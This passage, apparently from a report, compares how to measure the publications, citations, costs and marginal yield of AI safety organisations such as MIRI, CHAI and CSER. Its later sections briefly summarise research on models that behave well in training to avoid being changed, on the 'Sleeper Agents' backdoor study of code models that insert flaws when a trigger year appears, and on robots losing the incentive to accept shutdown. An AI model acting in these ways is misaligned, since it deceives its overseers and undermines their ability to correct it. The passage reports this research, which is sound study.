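The choice of rule matters just as much in recent data on safety papers, which covers 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, comes first. It has 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. If every organisation with an affiliated author gets full credit, Google DeepMind leads with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Company researchers often help with papers that other people lead, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much credit that help deserves.

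### Citations relative to the field

Citation counts are the usual way to weight papers by influence, and Riedel and Deibel added them up for each organisation. The totals were so unequal that the smaller ones were visible only in a second, magnified set of charts.

Some of that inequality comes from differences between fields, not merit. Machine learning is a huge field in which papers appear quickly and cite dozens of other recent papers. Legal scholars and philosophers are fewer and publish more slowly, often in books that citation indexes cover badly. A legal article from CSER and a conference paper from CHAI could be equally important to their own readers and still differ tenfold in citations.

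Field normalisation corrects for this by comparing each paper with others of its own kind. The standard formula for a group of papers is

mean normalised citation score = (1/N) Σ cᵢ/eᵢ

N is the number of papers in the group. For each paper i, cᵢ is the number of citations it has received, and eᵢ is the average number received by papers of the same field, year and type. Σ means the sum of the ratios cᵢ/eᵢ for all N papers. A paper with a ratio of 1 has the average number of citations for its kind.

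Suppose a law article from 2021 has 12 citations and the average law article from that year has 3. Its ratio is 12/3 = 4. A machine learning paper from 2021 has 90 citations and the average for its field is 60, so its ratio is 90/60 = 1.5. The machine learning paper has more than seven times as many citations, but the law article is cited much more relative to its field's average.

How the reviewer combines the ratios also matters for a centre that works in several fields. Suppose a centre has two papers, the law article above and a machine learning paper with 30 citations against an average of 60. The formula gives (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25, more than twice the average. A reviewer could instead divide the centre's total citations by the total expected, which gives (12 + 30)/(3 + 60) = 0.67, a third below average. The second result is lower because dividing the totals gives more weight to papers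 from heavily cited fields, while the formula weights every paper equally. The two methods agree when all of a group's papers have the same expected number of citations, so the choice is likely to matter much more for CFI than for CHAI, whose papers mostly belong to one field.

A mean also does not show how much an organisation has produced. A centre with one paper at a ratio of 4 has a mean of 4, while a centre with one paper at 4 and nine at 1 has a mean of only 1.3, even though it has produced nine more papers of average influence. A reviewer who wants to divide by cost should therefore start from the sum of the ratios, which is 4 for the first centre and 13 for the second, rather than the mean.

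### What normalisation cannot repair

Normalisation needs both a citation count and a field average, and many of these organisations' outputs have neither. Of the 358 web items in Riedel and Deibel's database, 106 were posts on the AI Alignment Forum and 38 on LessWrong, two sites where alignment researchers publish and argue. The database takes its citation counts from Google Scholar, which does not collect citations for such posts. Riedel suggested using comments and upvotes instead, but these depend on a site's own readers and have no equivalent for a journal article. Briefings for officials are even harder to score, because their intended readers don't write papers.

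The boundaries between fields are another source of error. Hua and Belfield's paper on competition law and AI companies could count as law or as AI research. If it had 12 citations, its ratio under the invented averages above would be 4 as law and 0.2 as machine learning. In safety research, it can also be unclear whether a paper belongs in the comparison at all. *TAI safety research*, a dataset of titles and abstracts labelled by whether each item concerns the safety of transformative AI, labels a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom as safety research. That paper estimates how often planets might be destroyed by events such as the formation of a microscopic black hole. Someone who accepted the label would still have to decide whether to compare the paper's citations with those of physics papers or AI papers.

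Averages for small groups of papers are unstable, because a few papers in any field receive most of the citations. If a centre has nine papers with a ratio of 0.5 and one with a ratio of 25, its mean is 2.95, but it would be 0.5 without the highly cited paper. A more robust measure is the share of a centre's papers that rank among the most cited tenth of their field. This centre's share is one in ten, the same as an average centre's.

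Dates cause errors of a similar size. Riedel and Deibel dated each preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Benjamin Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares, was available by 2017 and formally published in 2020. Suppose it had 40 citations at the end of 2020, when the average in its field was 10 for papers from 2017 and 1 for papers from 2020. Its ratio to the average would be 4 under the earlier date and 40 under the later one. The convention also lowers the totals for earlier years, because a 2017 preprint is moved to the 2020 total if it is published that year.

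Even perfect data would not settle what citations measure. Riedel and Deibel thought citations show at best how much people discuss a paper, and compared them to the most popular topics on Twitter, which are seldom the most important. Researchers cite papers they reject as well as papers they rely on. Work on the edge of AI safety, such as research on driverless cars, also draws citations from a large audience with no interest in controlling advanced AI. Riedel told Steinhardt that the useful figure would be citations from safety papers, but that collecting it for every candidate was too much work for a side project.

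### Arguments over using the numbers at all

Researchers in many fields have objected to rankings of this kind. The best-known protest is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012. It mainly criticises the use of the journal impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. Hiring committees and funders often used this figure to judge individual papers, but a journal's average is a poor guide to any one article in it. The declaration also asks assessors to consider datasets, software, and effects on policy and practice.

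The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and colleagues published in 2015, sets out ten principles for using research metrics, including that numbers should support expert judgement rather than replace it, and that assessors should measure a group against its own mission. Judged by mission, a count of conference papers might be a fair partial test of CHAI but a poor test of a centre that exists partly to advise governments. The manifesto also warns against false precision and against indicators that change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. If donors rewarded fractional paper counts, for example, organisations would have a reason to stop collaborating.

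Neither document rejects counting outright. The manifesto recommends normalised indicators, preferably based on a paper's rank within its field, and accepts that figures can expose expert reviewers' prejudices. For example, a referee who thinks of CFI as an ethics centre may reconsider after seeing a list of its technical papers.

Counts are most defensible for modest questions, such as whether an organisation published anything in a given period, who works with whom, and which papers a newcomer might read first. One reader of the announcement told Riedel and Deibel that the database had found relevant papers that a separate search would probably have missed. As with rival definitions of AI safety, a gap in output between organisations is more credible if it remains when the counting method changes, such as from full to fractional credit or from including preprints to excluding them, though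 it would not establish a gap in impact.

### Counts in 2026

Riedel and Deibel's method of building a bibliography by emailing specialist organisations would now miss most of the field's conference papers. Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, based on a language model's reading of titles and abstracts. In 2026 the total reached 999, or 8.3% of accepted papers, before NeurIPS had taken place. Specialist safety organisations or their funders were involved in 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 for which the full text was available.

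Conference counts are almost useless for comparing CSER with a technical group. Of the 2,328 safety papers at these three conferences between 2019 and 2026, only 26 were on policy and governance and 8 on strategy and forecasting. People who study those subjects mostly publish elsewhere.

Following citations avoids dependence on particular conferences, but it can miss work that rarely cites the papers the search starts from. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its creator, a former quantitative trader, began with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. A legal article that mostly cites statutes and court cases could easily fail the three-citation requirement. The creator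 acknowledged that blog posts were underrepresented, and readers soon noticed gaps even in technical work, including the absence of anything from *Distill*, an online journal known for its interpretability research.

The creator also thought that most of the 4,000 papers had little substance, and blamed academics who publish to advance their careers. That is one newcomer's impression, but AI tools have since made it easier to produce such papers. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where most machine learning research first appears, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 for September 2026, nearly double the figure two years earlier.

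Submissions to arXiv's main category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A raw count over those years would therefore favour an organisation that posts in the AI category over one that writes about law or history, even if neither had changed how much research it did. Moderators also complained of thin papers on very narrow topics and of "salami" papers, which result when authors split one study into several. Fractional counting does not correct for salami papers, because it gives each one a full point to divide.

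Thin papers also distort normalised citations. Suppose 100 papers in a field have 1,000 citations between them, so that eᵢ is 10. If authors add 100 papers that nobody cites, eᵢ falls to 5, and the ratio for a paper with 10 citations rises from 1 to 2 with no new citations. The new papers also cite other work, which raises its citation counts. A reviewer can't assume that the two effects cancel out, or that they are equally strong in law and in machine learning.

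On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in every subject. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Rejected papers count towards the limit. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the other authors, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. It would hardly restrict a research centre, since ten members could still submit 240 papers a year. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit. One month is too short to judge the policy, but counts of preprints from 2026 need more caution than those from 2020.

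Other rules affect some kinds of work more than others. The technology news site The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section began requiring outside peer review for review and position papers after a flood of AI-generated review articles. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are exempt. Researchers in governance and ethics often write position papers, so more of their work will now reach arXiv late or not at all. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, announced a 90-day pause on most new papers about AI, including theories about its future. It exempted empirical research on AI in society and papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted.

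Some informal work may become easier to count. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a new peer-reviewed publication, describes the system of preprints, technical reports and forum posts as fast but very uneven, with a few popular pieces getting deep scrutiny and the rest often getting no expert review. Riedel is one of the new journal's two managing editors, according to *The Alignment Journal*. If researchers start submitting work to the journal that they would once have posted on a forum, the number of formal alignment papers will rise even if they do no more research.

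## Relating output to money and staff

A centre's yield is its number of papers divided by the money or staff used to produce them, so an error in either figure can distort it equally. If a reviewer mistakenly doubles a centre's costs, its yield halves, just as it would if the reviewer had missed half its papers.

A reviewer can easily overestimate or underestimate what a broad-mandate centre spends on AI safety. CSER's budget pays for research on pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. *Support us*, CSER's appeal to donors, lists influence on the Pope's encyclical on climate change among the centre's achievements. If a reviewer counts only the AI papers but divides by the whole budget, the cost of the climate work is included and the centre looks too expensive. But universities also pay for salaries, rooms and administrators that never appear in the figure a centre gives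 to donors, and leaving these out makes the centre look too cheap.

### What the four organisations spend

The most nearly comparable figures come from a private donor who reviewed the field every year and compared each organisation's research with its budget. They cover three of the four organisations for 2020 and 2021. The last column of the table adds the newest figures available.

| Organisation | 2020 | 2021 | Newest figure |
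|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | $854,000 | $1.3 million | Plan of about $1.3 million for 2022 |
| CHAI | $1.65 million | $1.25 million | Plan of about $1.75 million for 2022 |
| MIRI | $7.5 million | About the same | About $7.1 million in 2025; about $8 million budgeted for 2026 |
| CFI | None found | None found | £10 million grant over ten years from 2016, shared with other universities |

The pandemic distorted spending in both years. CHAI spent a little over half of the $2.2 million it had planned for 2021. MIRI spent more than it had planned in 2020, partly because it set up places outside Berkeley where researchers could live and work together in quarantine. MIRI later reported yearly expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million for 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, which fits the donor's figure.

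The CSER figures probably have the wrong currency sign. A year earlier, the same donor had reported that CSER spent £854,000 in 2019–20 and planned to spend about £1.2 million in 2020–21. The digits for 2020 are identical, so someone seems to have replaced the pound sign with a dollar sign without converting the amount. If the same thing happened to the 2021 figure, CSER spent £1.3 million that year, or about $1.8 million at that year's average exchange rate.

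MIRI is the only one of the four whose recent finances are public. It is an independent American charity, so it files a public tax return, and it also explains its budget to donors. CSER, CFI and CHAI belong to universities and do not appear to publish their own annual accounts. Anyone comparing all four in 2026 therefore has to set MIRI's current budget beside figures for CSER and CHAI that are about five years old.

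### Costs outside the budget

CFI's grant averages £1 million a year. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, counted ten projects in the centre's early years, which would make about £100,000 a year for each. But Cambridge shared the money with Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley. When the Leverhulme Trust announced the grant, Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that it would let the institute greatly expand its research. To find CFI's cost per paper, a reviewer would have to include the other universities' papers or subtract their shares of the grant. Otherwise a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley could count as CHAI's output while its cost counted as CFI's.

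The grant is also unlikely to have covered everything done in CFI's name. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) explains what a university must contribute if it wants one of these grants. Under the terms of earlier rounds, the trust pays for someone to take over part of a centre leader's teaching, up to a third of a full-time post over three years. But a director has to give time for ten years, and the university covers the rest. Academics who take part without leading anything get no teaching cover. Glasgow also suggests that the host fund one doctoral student for every £1 million of grant, waive fees for some international students and charge less for facilities. It says departments should expect to lose at least 10% on the costings. This is guidance for a new round of bids at another university, so it does not show what Cambridge gave CFI. By Glasgow's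 rule of thumb, though, the host of a £10 million centre would fund ten doctoral students on top of the grant.

Universities generally lose money on research. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) compares their research income with the full cost of the research, including buildings and administration. Institutions in England and Northern Ireland recovered 66.6% of that cost, leaving a shortfall of almost £5.49 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again*. At that rate, research that brings in £1 costs about £1.50. If CSER were average, £1.3 million of spending from grants and gifts would imply a full cost of about £1.95 million. CSER may well not be average, since the 66.6% covers all subjects, from philosophy to physics that needs laboratories.

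Cambridge has also supported CSER more directly, through the Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research within the university. In 2018 the trust awarded £668,145 over five years towards the centre's salaries, according to its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). Spread evenly, that is about £134,000 a year, or roughly a sixth of the spending CSER reported for 2019–20. It is unclear whether that figure included this money.

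BERI's support makes the costs of both CSER and CHAI harder to measure. BERI spent about $2.3 million in 2021, mostly on engineers, assistants and other help for university groups, and both centres were among its main partners. A paper that a BERI engineer helped to write counts towards CHAI's output, but the engineer's pay is in BERI's accounts.

MIRI, by contrast, has to pay for its own offices and administrators. In its 2026 budget, MIRI set aside about $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, so operations take nearly a third of the total. The research costs $2.3 million if a reviewer counts only direct spending, or about $3.4 million with a proportional share of operations. Comparing MIRI's full budget per paper with a university centre's grants per paper would include MIRI's administrative costs but hardly any of the university centre's.

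Whether to include the university's contribution depends on who is asking. For a private donor, the subsidy is a benefit because it makes a gift go further. For someone asking what society gets for its resources, a lecturer's time costs the same whoever pays for it. Cambridge might reasonably count only its own contribution and ask what else it could have done with the money.

### Sempere's classification of CSER's researchers

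To judge CSER's AI work against its own costs, a reviewer needs to know how much of CSER's budget goes to that work. CSER does not appear to publish this figure, so reviewers often look at what the staff work on instead. Nuño Sempere, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), classed about 5 CSER researchers as "aligned", about 4 as uncertain and about 14 as "unaligned or unproductive". There were also 6 support staff.

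Sempere reached these numbers by skimming the past research of the people on CSER's website and judging whether it had high value from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. Sempere labelled the section "Unmitigated inside view", meaning a personal judgement not tempered by outside evidence. Commenters objected that it was "almost unfairly subjective", and Sempere included the objection in the text. Readers who disagreed could use the team page to work out a percentage by their own values.

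The category "unaligned or unproductive" also groups people who write excellent papers on subjects Sempere considers unimportant with people who write nothing. A university might want to keep the first and not the second. Quick judgements of this kind can also be wrong. Sempere acknowledged this, estimating that an earlier post evaluating 24 grants contained two significant mistakes. Another post had significant errors about at least three of ten prize-winning essays. At that rate, about seven of the 23 researchers would be in the wrong group, which is more people than Sempere called aligned.

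Even a perfect classification would not show how much of the budget was spent on AI, because "aligned" did not mean working on AI. A biologist trying to prevent engineered pandemics could count as aligned, while a lawyer studying bias in AI systems might not.

Still, the classification at least gives an idea of how much difference the allocation of costs could make.

### Cost per item in 2021

In the review of 2021, the donor wrote a paragraph on each of 5 items from CSER, 12 from CHAI and 4 from MIRI. Dividing each organisation's spending by these counts gives:

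- CSER: $1.3 million ÷ 5 = $260,000
- CHAI: $1.25 million ÷ 12 ≈ $104,000
- MIRI: $7.5 million ÷ 4 ≈ $1.9 million

On these figures, an item from CSER cost two and a half times as much as one from CHAI. But the donor had left out CSER's work on subjects other than AI, so the calculation divides the cost of all the centre's work by only five AI items. Sempere's classification allows a rough correction. If only the 5 aligned researchers out of 23 worked on relevant subjects, and each researcher cost the same, AI's share of the budget would be 5/23. Adding the 4 uncertain researchers raises the share to 9/23. This method spreads the cost of support staff evenly over the researchers, so that cost needs no separate adjustment.

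| Share of CSER's spending charged to AI | Cost per item if CSER spent $1.3 million | Cost per item if it spent £1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | $260,000 | $359,000 |
| 9/23 | $102,000 | $140,000 |
| 5/23 | $57,000 | $78,000 |

CHAI's cost stays at $104,000. With the published dollar figure, CSER starts out much more expensive than CHAI but becomes slightly cheaper at 9/23 and much cheaper at 5/23. If the figure was in pounds, CSER is cheaper only at 5/23. Either a quick reading of a staff page or a wrong currency sign is enough to reverse the ranking, so it is of little use to a donor.

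There are other reasons not to treat any of these numbers as a price. CHAI's 12 items were a sample of the pieces that seemed most interesting to the donor, who said that CHAI and its associated academics produced far more than one review could cover. If CHAI had 23 relevant items that year, each would have cost about $54,000, less than the lowest figure for CSER. Some of those academics probably also drew their salaries from elsewhere.

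MIRI kept most of its research private, so its figure of $1.9 million per item is the cost of all its work divided by the small part it published. It is not an estimate of what one more item would cost. One of the four items was a mathematical paper by Scott Garrabrant on inferring the order of events from data, two were transcripts of discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the fourth announced a prize for training data. The year 2021 was also unusual because most of MIRI's engineers had left after it gave up its main research programme.

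Counting items this way also gives equal weight to very different kinds of work. CHAI's 12 items include a blog post by Andrew Critch about how competition between AI companies could end in disaster, and a contest in which programmers trained agents to build waterfalls in Minecraft. CSER's 5 include Hua and Belfield's long analysis of competition law. A contest or a legal analysis takes months, but a good blog post may take a week and persuade more people.

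The donor also credited joint work to the lead organisation. At least three more items in the review had co-authors from CSER, and at least four more had co-authors from CHAI. Counting these in full raises the totals to 8 for CSER and 16 for CHAI. The cost per item is then about $163,000 for CSER, using its whole budget in dollars, and about $78,000 for CHAI. Fractional counting would give results between these and the original ones.

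Timing also affects the comparison, because research published in 2021 was often paid for in 2020. Dividing each centre's 2020 budget by its number of 2021 items gives about $171,000 per item for CSER and $138,000 for CHAI. This gap is much smaller, though the figures again make no allowance for CSER's work on other subjects. CHAI's cost per item looked especially low in 2021 partly because the pandemic cut its spending while papers from earlier work kept appearing. An average over several years would be fairer, except for MIRI, whose work changed too much.

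Output can also be divided by staff time, which avoids exchange rates and the high cost of living in Berkeley. However, a web page lists people, not hours. Dividing CSER's reported $1.3 million by the 29 people whom Sempere counted gives about $45,000 each, or $62,000 if the figure was in pounds. That seems too little for Cambridge salaries, pensions and running costs, so some of them probably worked part-time or were paid from another budget. Staff time also hides differences in pay. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which promotes long-term thinking in the British Parliament, spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020. Sempere found this very inexpensive, but thought the group could probably pay its staff better. Such a group may produce a lot per dollar because its employees accept low wages, and it may not find more people who will.

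### Average and marginal yield

All of these calculations estimate an average. A donor deciding where to send the next gift needs the marginal yield, which is what the additional money would achieve:

marginal yield = additional reduction in risk ÷ additional spending

Suppose a centre spends $1 million a year and completes ten equally useful projects, at an average cost of $100,000 each. If its director has already funded the best ideas, another $200,000 might produce only one more project of the same value, making the marginal yield half the average. Another centre with the same record might have two promising projects stalled because it lacks a programmer. If $100,000 could finish both, its marginal yield would be twice the average.

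ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a disaster such as nuclear war, used a model that makes the same distinction. The model gave about 95% confidence that money for ALLFED's field would do more good at the current margin than money for AI safety, but only about 60% for the hundred-millionth dollar. The first dollars pay for the most urgent work, so later ones should achieve less. When Sempere used different assumptions, the results fell to about 50% and 15%, although Sempere thought the 15% was too low. A field that is a good place for a small gift can therefore be a doubtful one for a large gift, and the estimates depend heavily on who chooses the model's assumptions.

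For donors in 2021, average and marginal yield differed considerably. CHAI had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly six years of planned spending. MIRI had about $30 million, enough for about five years, and was not running a fundraiser. A gift to either would probably have gone unspent for years, whatever the average cost of a paper. CSER's grants were due to start running out in early 2022 and to end by mid-2024. A new gift there might have kept a researcher in post, and its marginal yield would have depended mainly on which researcher.

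MIRI's financial position has since changed. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, enough for two years at its projected budget. Its appeal had a target of $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, made up of just over $1.8 million from donors and all of a $1.6 million matching grant. While the match lasted, each dollar from a donor brought MIRI two dollars. The second dollar was not extra money for AI safety if the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which provided the match, would otherwise have given it to another safety group. After the match ran out, a further dollar would at first mostly have rebuilt MIRI's reserves. Reserves are useful because an organisation with two years' money can hire for long projects, but they don't produce another policy paper that year.

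Restricting a gift to AI solves the problem at a broad-mandate centre only if the centre doesn't move its other money in response. Suppose a centre spends $400,000 of unrestricted funds on AI and receives another $100,000 for AI alone. If the director then moves $60,000 of the unrestricted money to pandemics, spending on AI rises by only $40,000, even though the donor's receipt will list the whole gift as AI funding. But if restricted grants covered the rest of CSER's work, a donor to the AI programme would not be paying for research on volcanoes, and counting the centre's whole budget as spending on AI would be plainly wrong.

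What another donation achieves also depends on whom a centre can hire. Sempere thought that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had grown quickly because it did not look specifically for members of the effective altruism movement. CSER and CFI can likewise recruit from many university disciplines, whereas an alignment group has fewer candidates. But a centre that hires widely may also add people whose work has little to do with AI risk, which was Sempere's complaint about CSER. A donor can ask directors whom they would hire next and what that person would work on, though the answer may be vague. In late 2025 MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more, partly because it did not know how much donors would give.

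## What technical alignment research achieved

Like a policy report, an alignment paper is an output, and it changes no AI system unless a developer uses its results. Readers tend to judge papers less strictly than reports because a proof or an experiment looks like progress in itself, while a briefing for ministers clearly achieves nothing until somebody acts on it. A technical result usually has to pass through four steps before it reduces risk.

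| Step | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The result is correct | Specialists check the proof, or rerun the experiment from released code |
| Others can replicate it | An independent team gets the same result, preferably on different models |
| A developer adopts it | A training paper or safety report for a released model describes the method |
| Systems behave more safely | The same model does better with the method than without it, on tests that nobody used in training |

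Companies keep many training details private, so an outsider who looks for adoption in published methods will miss some of it. Usually only someone with access to the model can make the comparison in the last row. Some work can also influence developers without appearing in any training method, such as when a new concept changes which experiments they run.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

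The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research dates from 2016. Open Philanthropy, an American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI sent it five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check, and one was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

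Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI was keeping the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

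Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant MIRI's research agenda was to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The advisers generally did not think solving the problems on the agenda would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one clear exception, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

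The five results were only part of MIRI's work, so that comparison is less damning than it sounds beside MIRI's 2015 spending of $1.65 million. The funder also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, so the review was closer to an estimate of marginal yield than of average yield. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, since they lacked time for enough discussion. The prediction came true, but it would have in either case, so it doesn't help to decide who was right.

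Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its own verdict, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years. It attributed the increase largely to one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of the result that had been confidential in 2016. By then it also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement. It was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions.

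The result was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before working them out. Someone who has not computed the billionth digit of pi should assign a 10% probability to it being 7 and revise that figure as the calculation proceeds. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

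Mathematicians with no view on AI risk could recognise some of MIRI's work as an advance. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports that Jan Leike, with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein, solved a longstanding problem in game theory. The problem was to find a set of strategies broad enough that players who learn about each other can consider the strategies their opponents actually use. Such a result completes the first step in the table but not the other three.

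MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) acknowledged that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and said they were not supposed to. The aim was "deconfusion", which meant making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. This aim is coherent, but failure is hard to detect because a theory that nobody uses might still have clarified something.

### Secrecy and the failure of 2020

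In the 2018 announcement, MIRI also said it would keep most results private unless it decided to release them. By then its engineers were writing software to test ideas for the programme begun in 2017. That programme sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through repeated small adjustments. MIRI hoped the alternative would produce systems people could understand and direct.

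MIRI's main reason for secrecy was that such insights might help others build powerful AI sooner. It contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits on the error in a computation, and its inventor could safely share it because it makes nothing faster. Probability theory cannot sort pictures on its own, but researchers drew on it heavily when they developed machine learning. MIRI thought it could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time.

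MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and more difficulty recruiting. It also acknowledged that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. An empty publication list could mean that MIRI had made discoveries too dangerous to share, or that it had found nothing worth publishing. Donors had to rely on MIRI's own account, which gave them little warning. In November 2018 none of the people involved expected the research to end soon. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year". In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

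A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. So far that year, MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support, $4.38 million of it from Open Philanthropy.

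A published failure is useful when it stops other people repeating it. Its value to them is roughly

cost of the repeat attempts × chance that others would make them × chance that the report persuades them not to

Suppose two groups would each have spent $3 million on the same approach. A full technical report with a 50% chance of persuading each group to drop it would save $3 million on average. A short announcement with a 5% chance would save $300,000. MIRI's statement was closer to the short announcement, since it gave few technical details and could not identify the cause of the failure. It was more valuable inside MIRI, where it freed people and money for other work. MIRI also deserves some credit for its candour, because an organisation that keeps its research secret can easily hide its failures.

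A failed project may still have been a good bet. A donor who funds projects with a 5% chance of an enormous benefit should expect 19 in 20 to fail. But only the people running this project could estimate its chance of success, and their expectation in 2018 that it would last proved too optimistic. One mistaken forecast doesn't establish poor judgement, but it gives donors a reason to want an outsider to read private work and publish a verdict, much as Christiano and Dewey did for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

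The 2020 verdict applied to the programme begun in 2017. MIRI continued other theoretical research and still published some of it, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. MIRI (2024) judged that the whole field had moved too slowly, but it was comparing progress with how large it believed the problem to be, so this judgement cannot be used to rank MIRI against CHAI or CFI.

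### Ideas that developers took up later

MIRI's concepts have had more visible influence than its software. One is corrigibility, which means that a system doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) attacked alignment theory as a guide to machine learning research, but named corrigibility as an example of speculation that helps identify possible failures.

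In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI mentioned a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and three others. It appeared in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization", which distinguished the goal that training rewards from the goal that a trained system comes to pursue. The paper warned that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during training to avoid being changed.

In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, led a study that drew on this idea, "Sleeper Agents". The team trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A developer had therefore used the concept to design an experiment, although making a model with a hidden fault is very different from making a released model safer.

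A reviewer in 2020 would have found no adoption, so the date of an assessment matters greatly for theoretical work. The value of an early idea also depends on how soon someone else would have had it. If other researchers would have reached the same distinction two years later, the 2019 paper put the field two years ahead, and those who ran the experiments would still deserve part of the credit.

One advantage of theory is that researchers can do it before dangerous systems exist. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* scored safety papers on how much they depended on advances in capability. Papers on theory and agent foundations had a median score of 1, compared with 3 for papers on evaluations and benchmarks. The median was 2 across all the papers and 3 among the most cited quarter. Citation counts may therefore favour work on current models over theory intended for later ones.

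### CHAI's assistance games

CHAI's best-known idea is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced in a 2016 paper. Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. In these games, a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows at first, so the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

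Suppose a robot tidying an attic finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants the box gone and a 40% chance that the letters are precious. Throwing the box away would gain 10 points in the first case and lose 20 in the second. Asking the owner would lose 1 point for the interruption.

- Throw the box away: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Leave it alone: 0
- Ask, then do as the owner says: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

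The robot asks because asking serves the owner best, so it needs no separate rule to make it ask. The same reasoning gives it a motive to let the owner switch it off, since an owner who tries to do so probably knows something the robot does not.

The robot's incentive to ask weakens as it becomes more confident. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only while the robot is less than 95% confident that the owner wants the box gone. Above that level it throws the box away, even if its confidence comes from a programmer's mistake. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, generalised this objection in 2018 by showing that errors in a robot's assumptions about possible rewards can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Assistance games explain why uncertainty helps, but they still rely on someone giving the robot the right uncertainty.

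The method that made chatbots follow instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback, looks similar. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula is

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the scores imply that people choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

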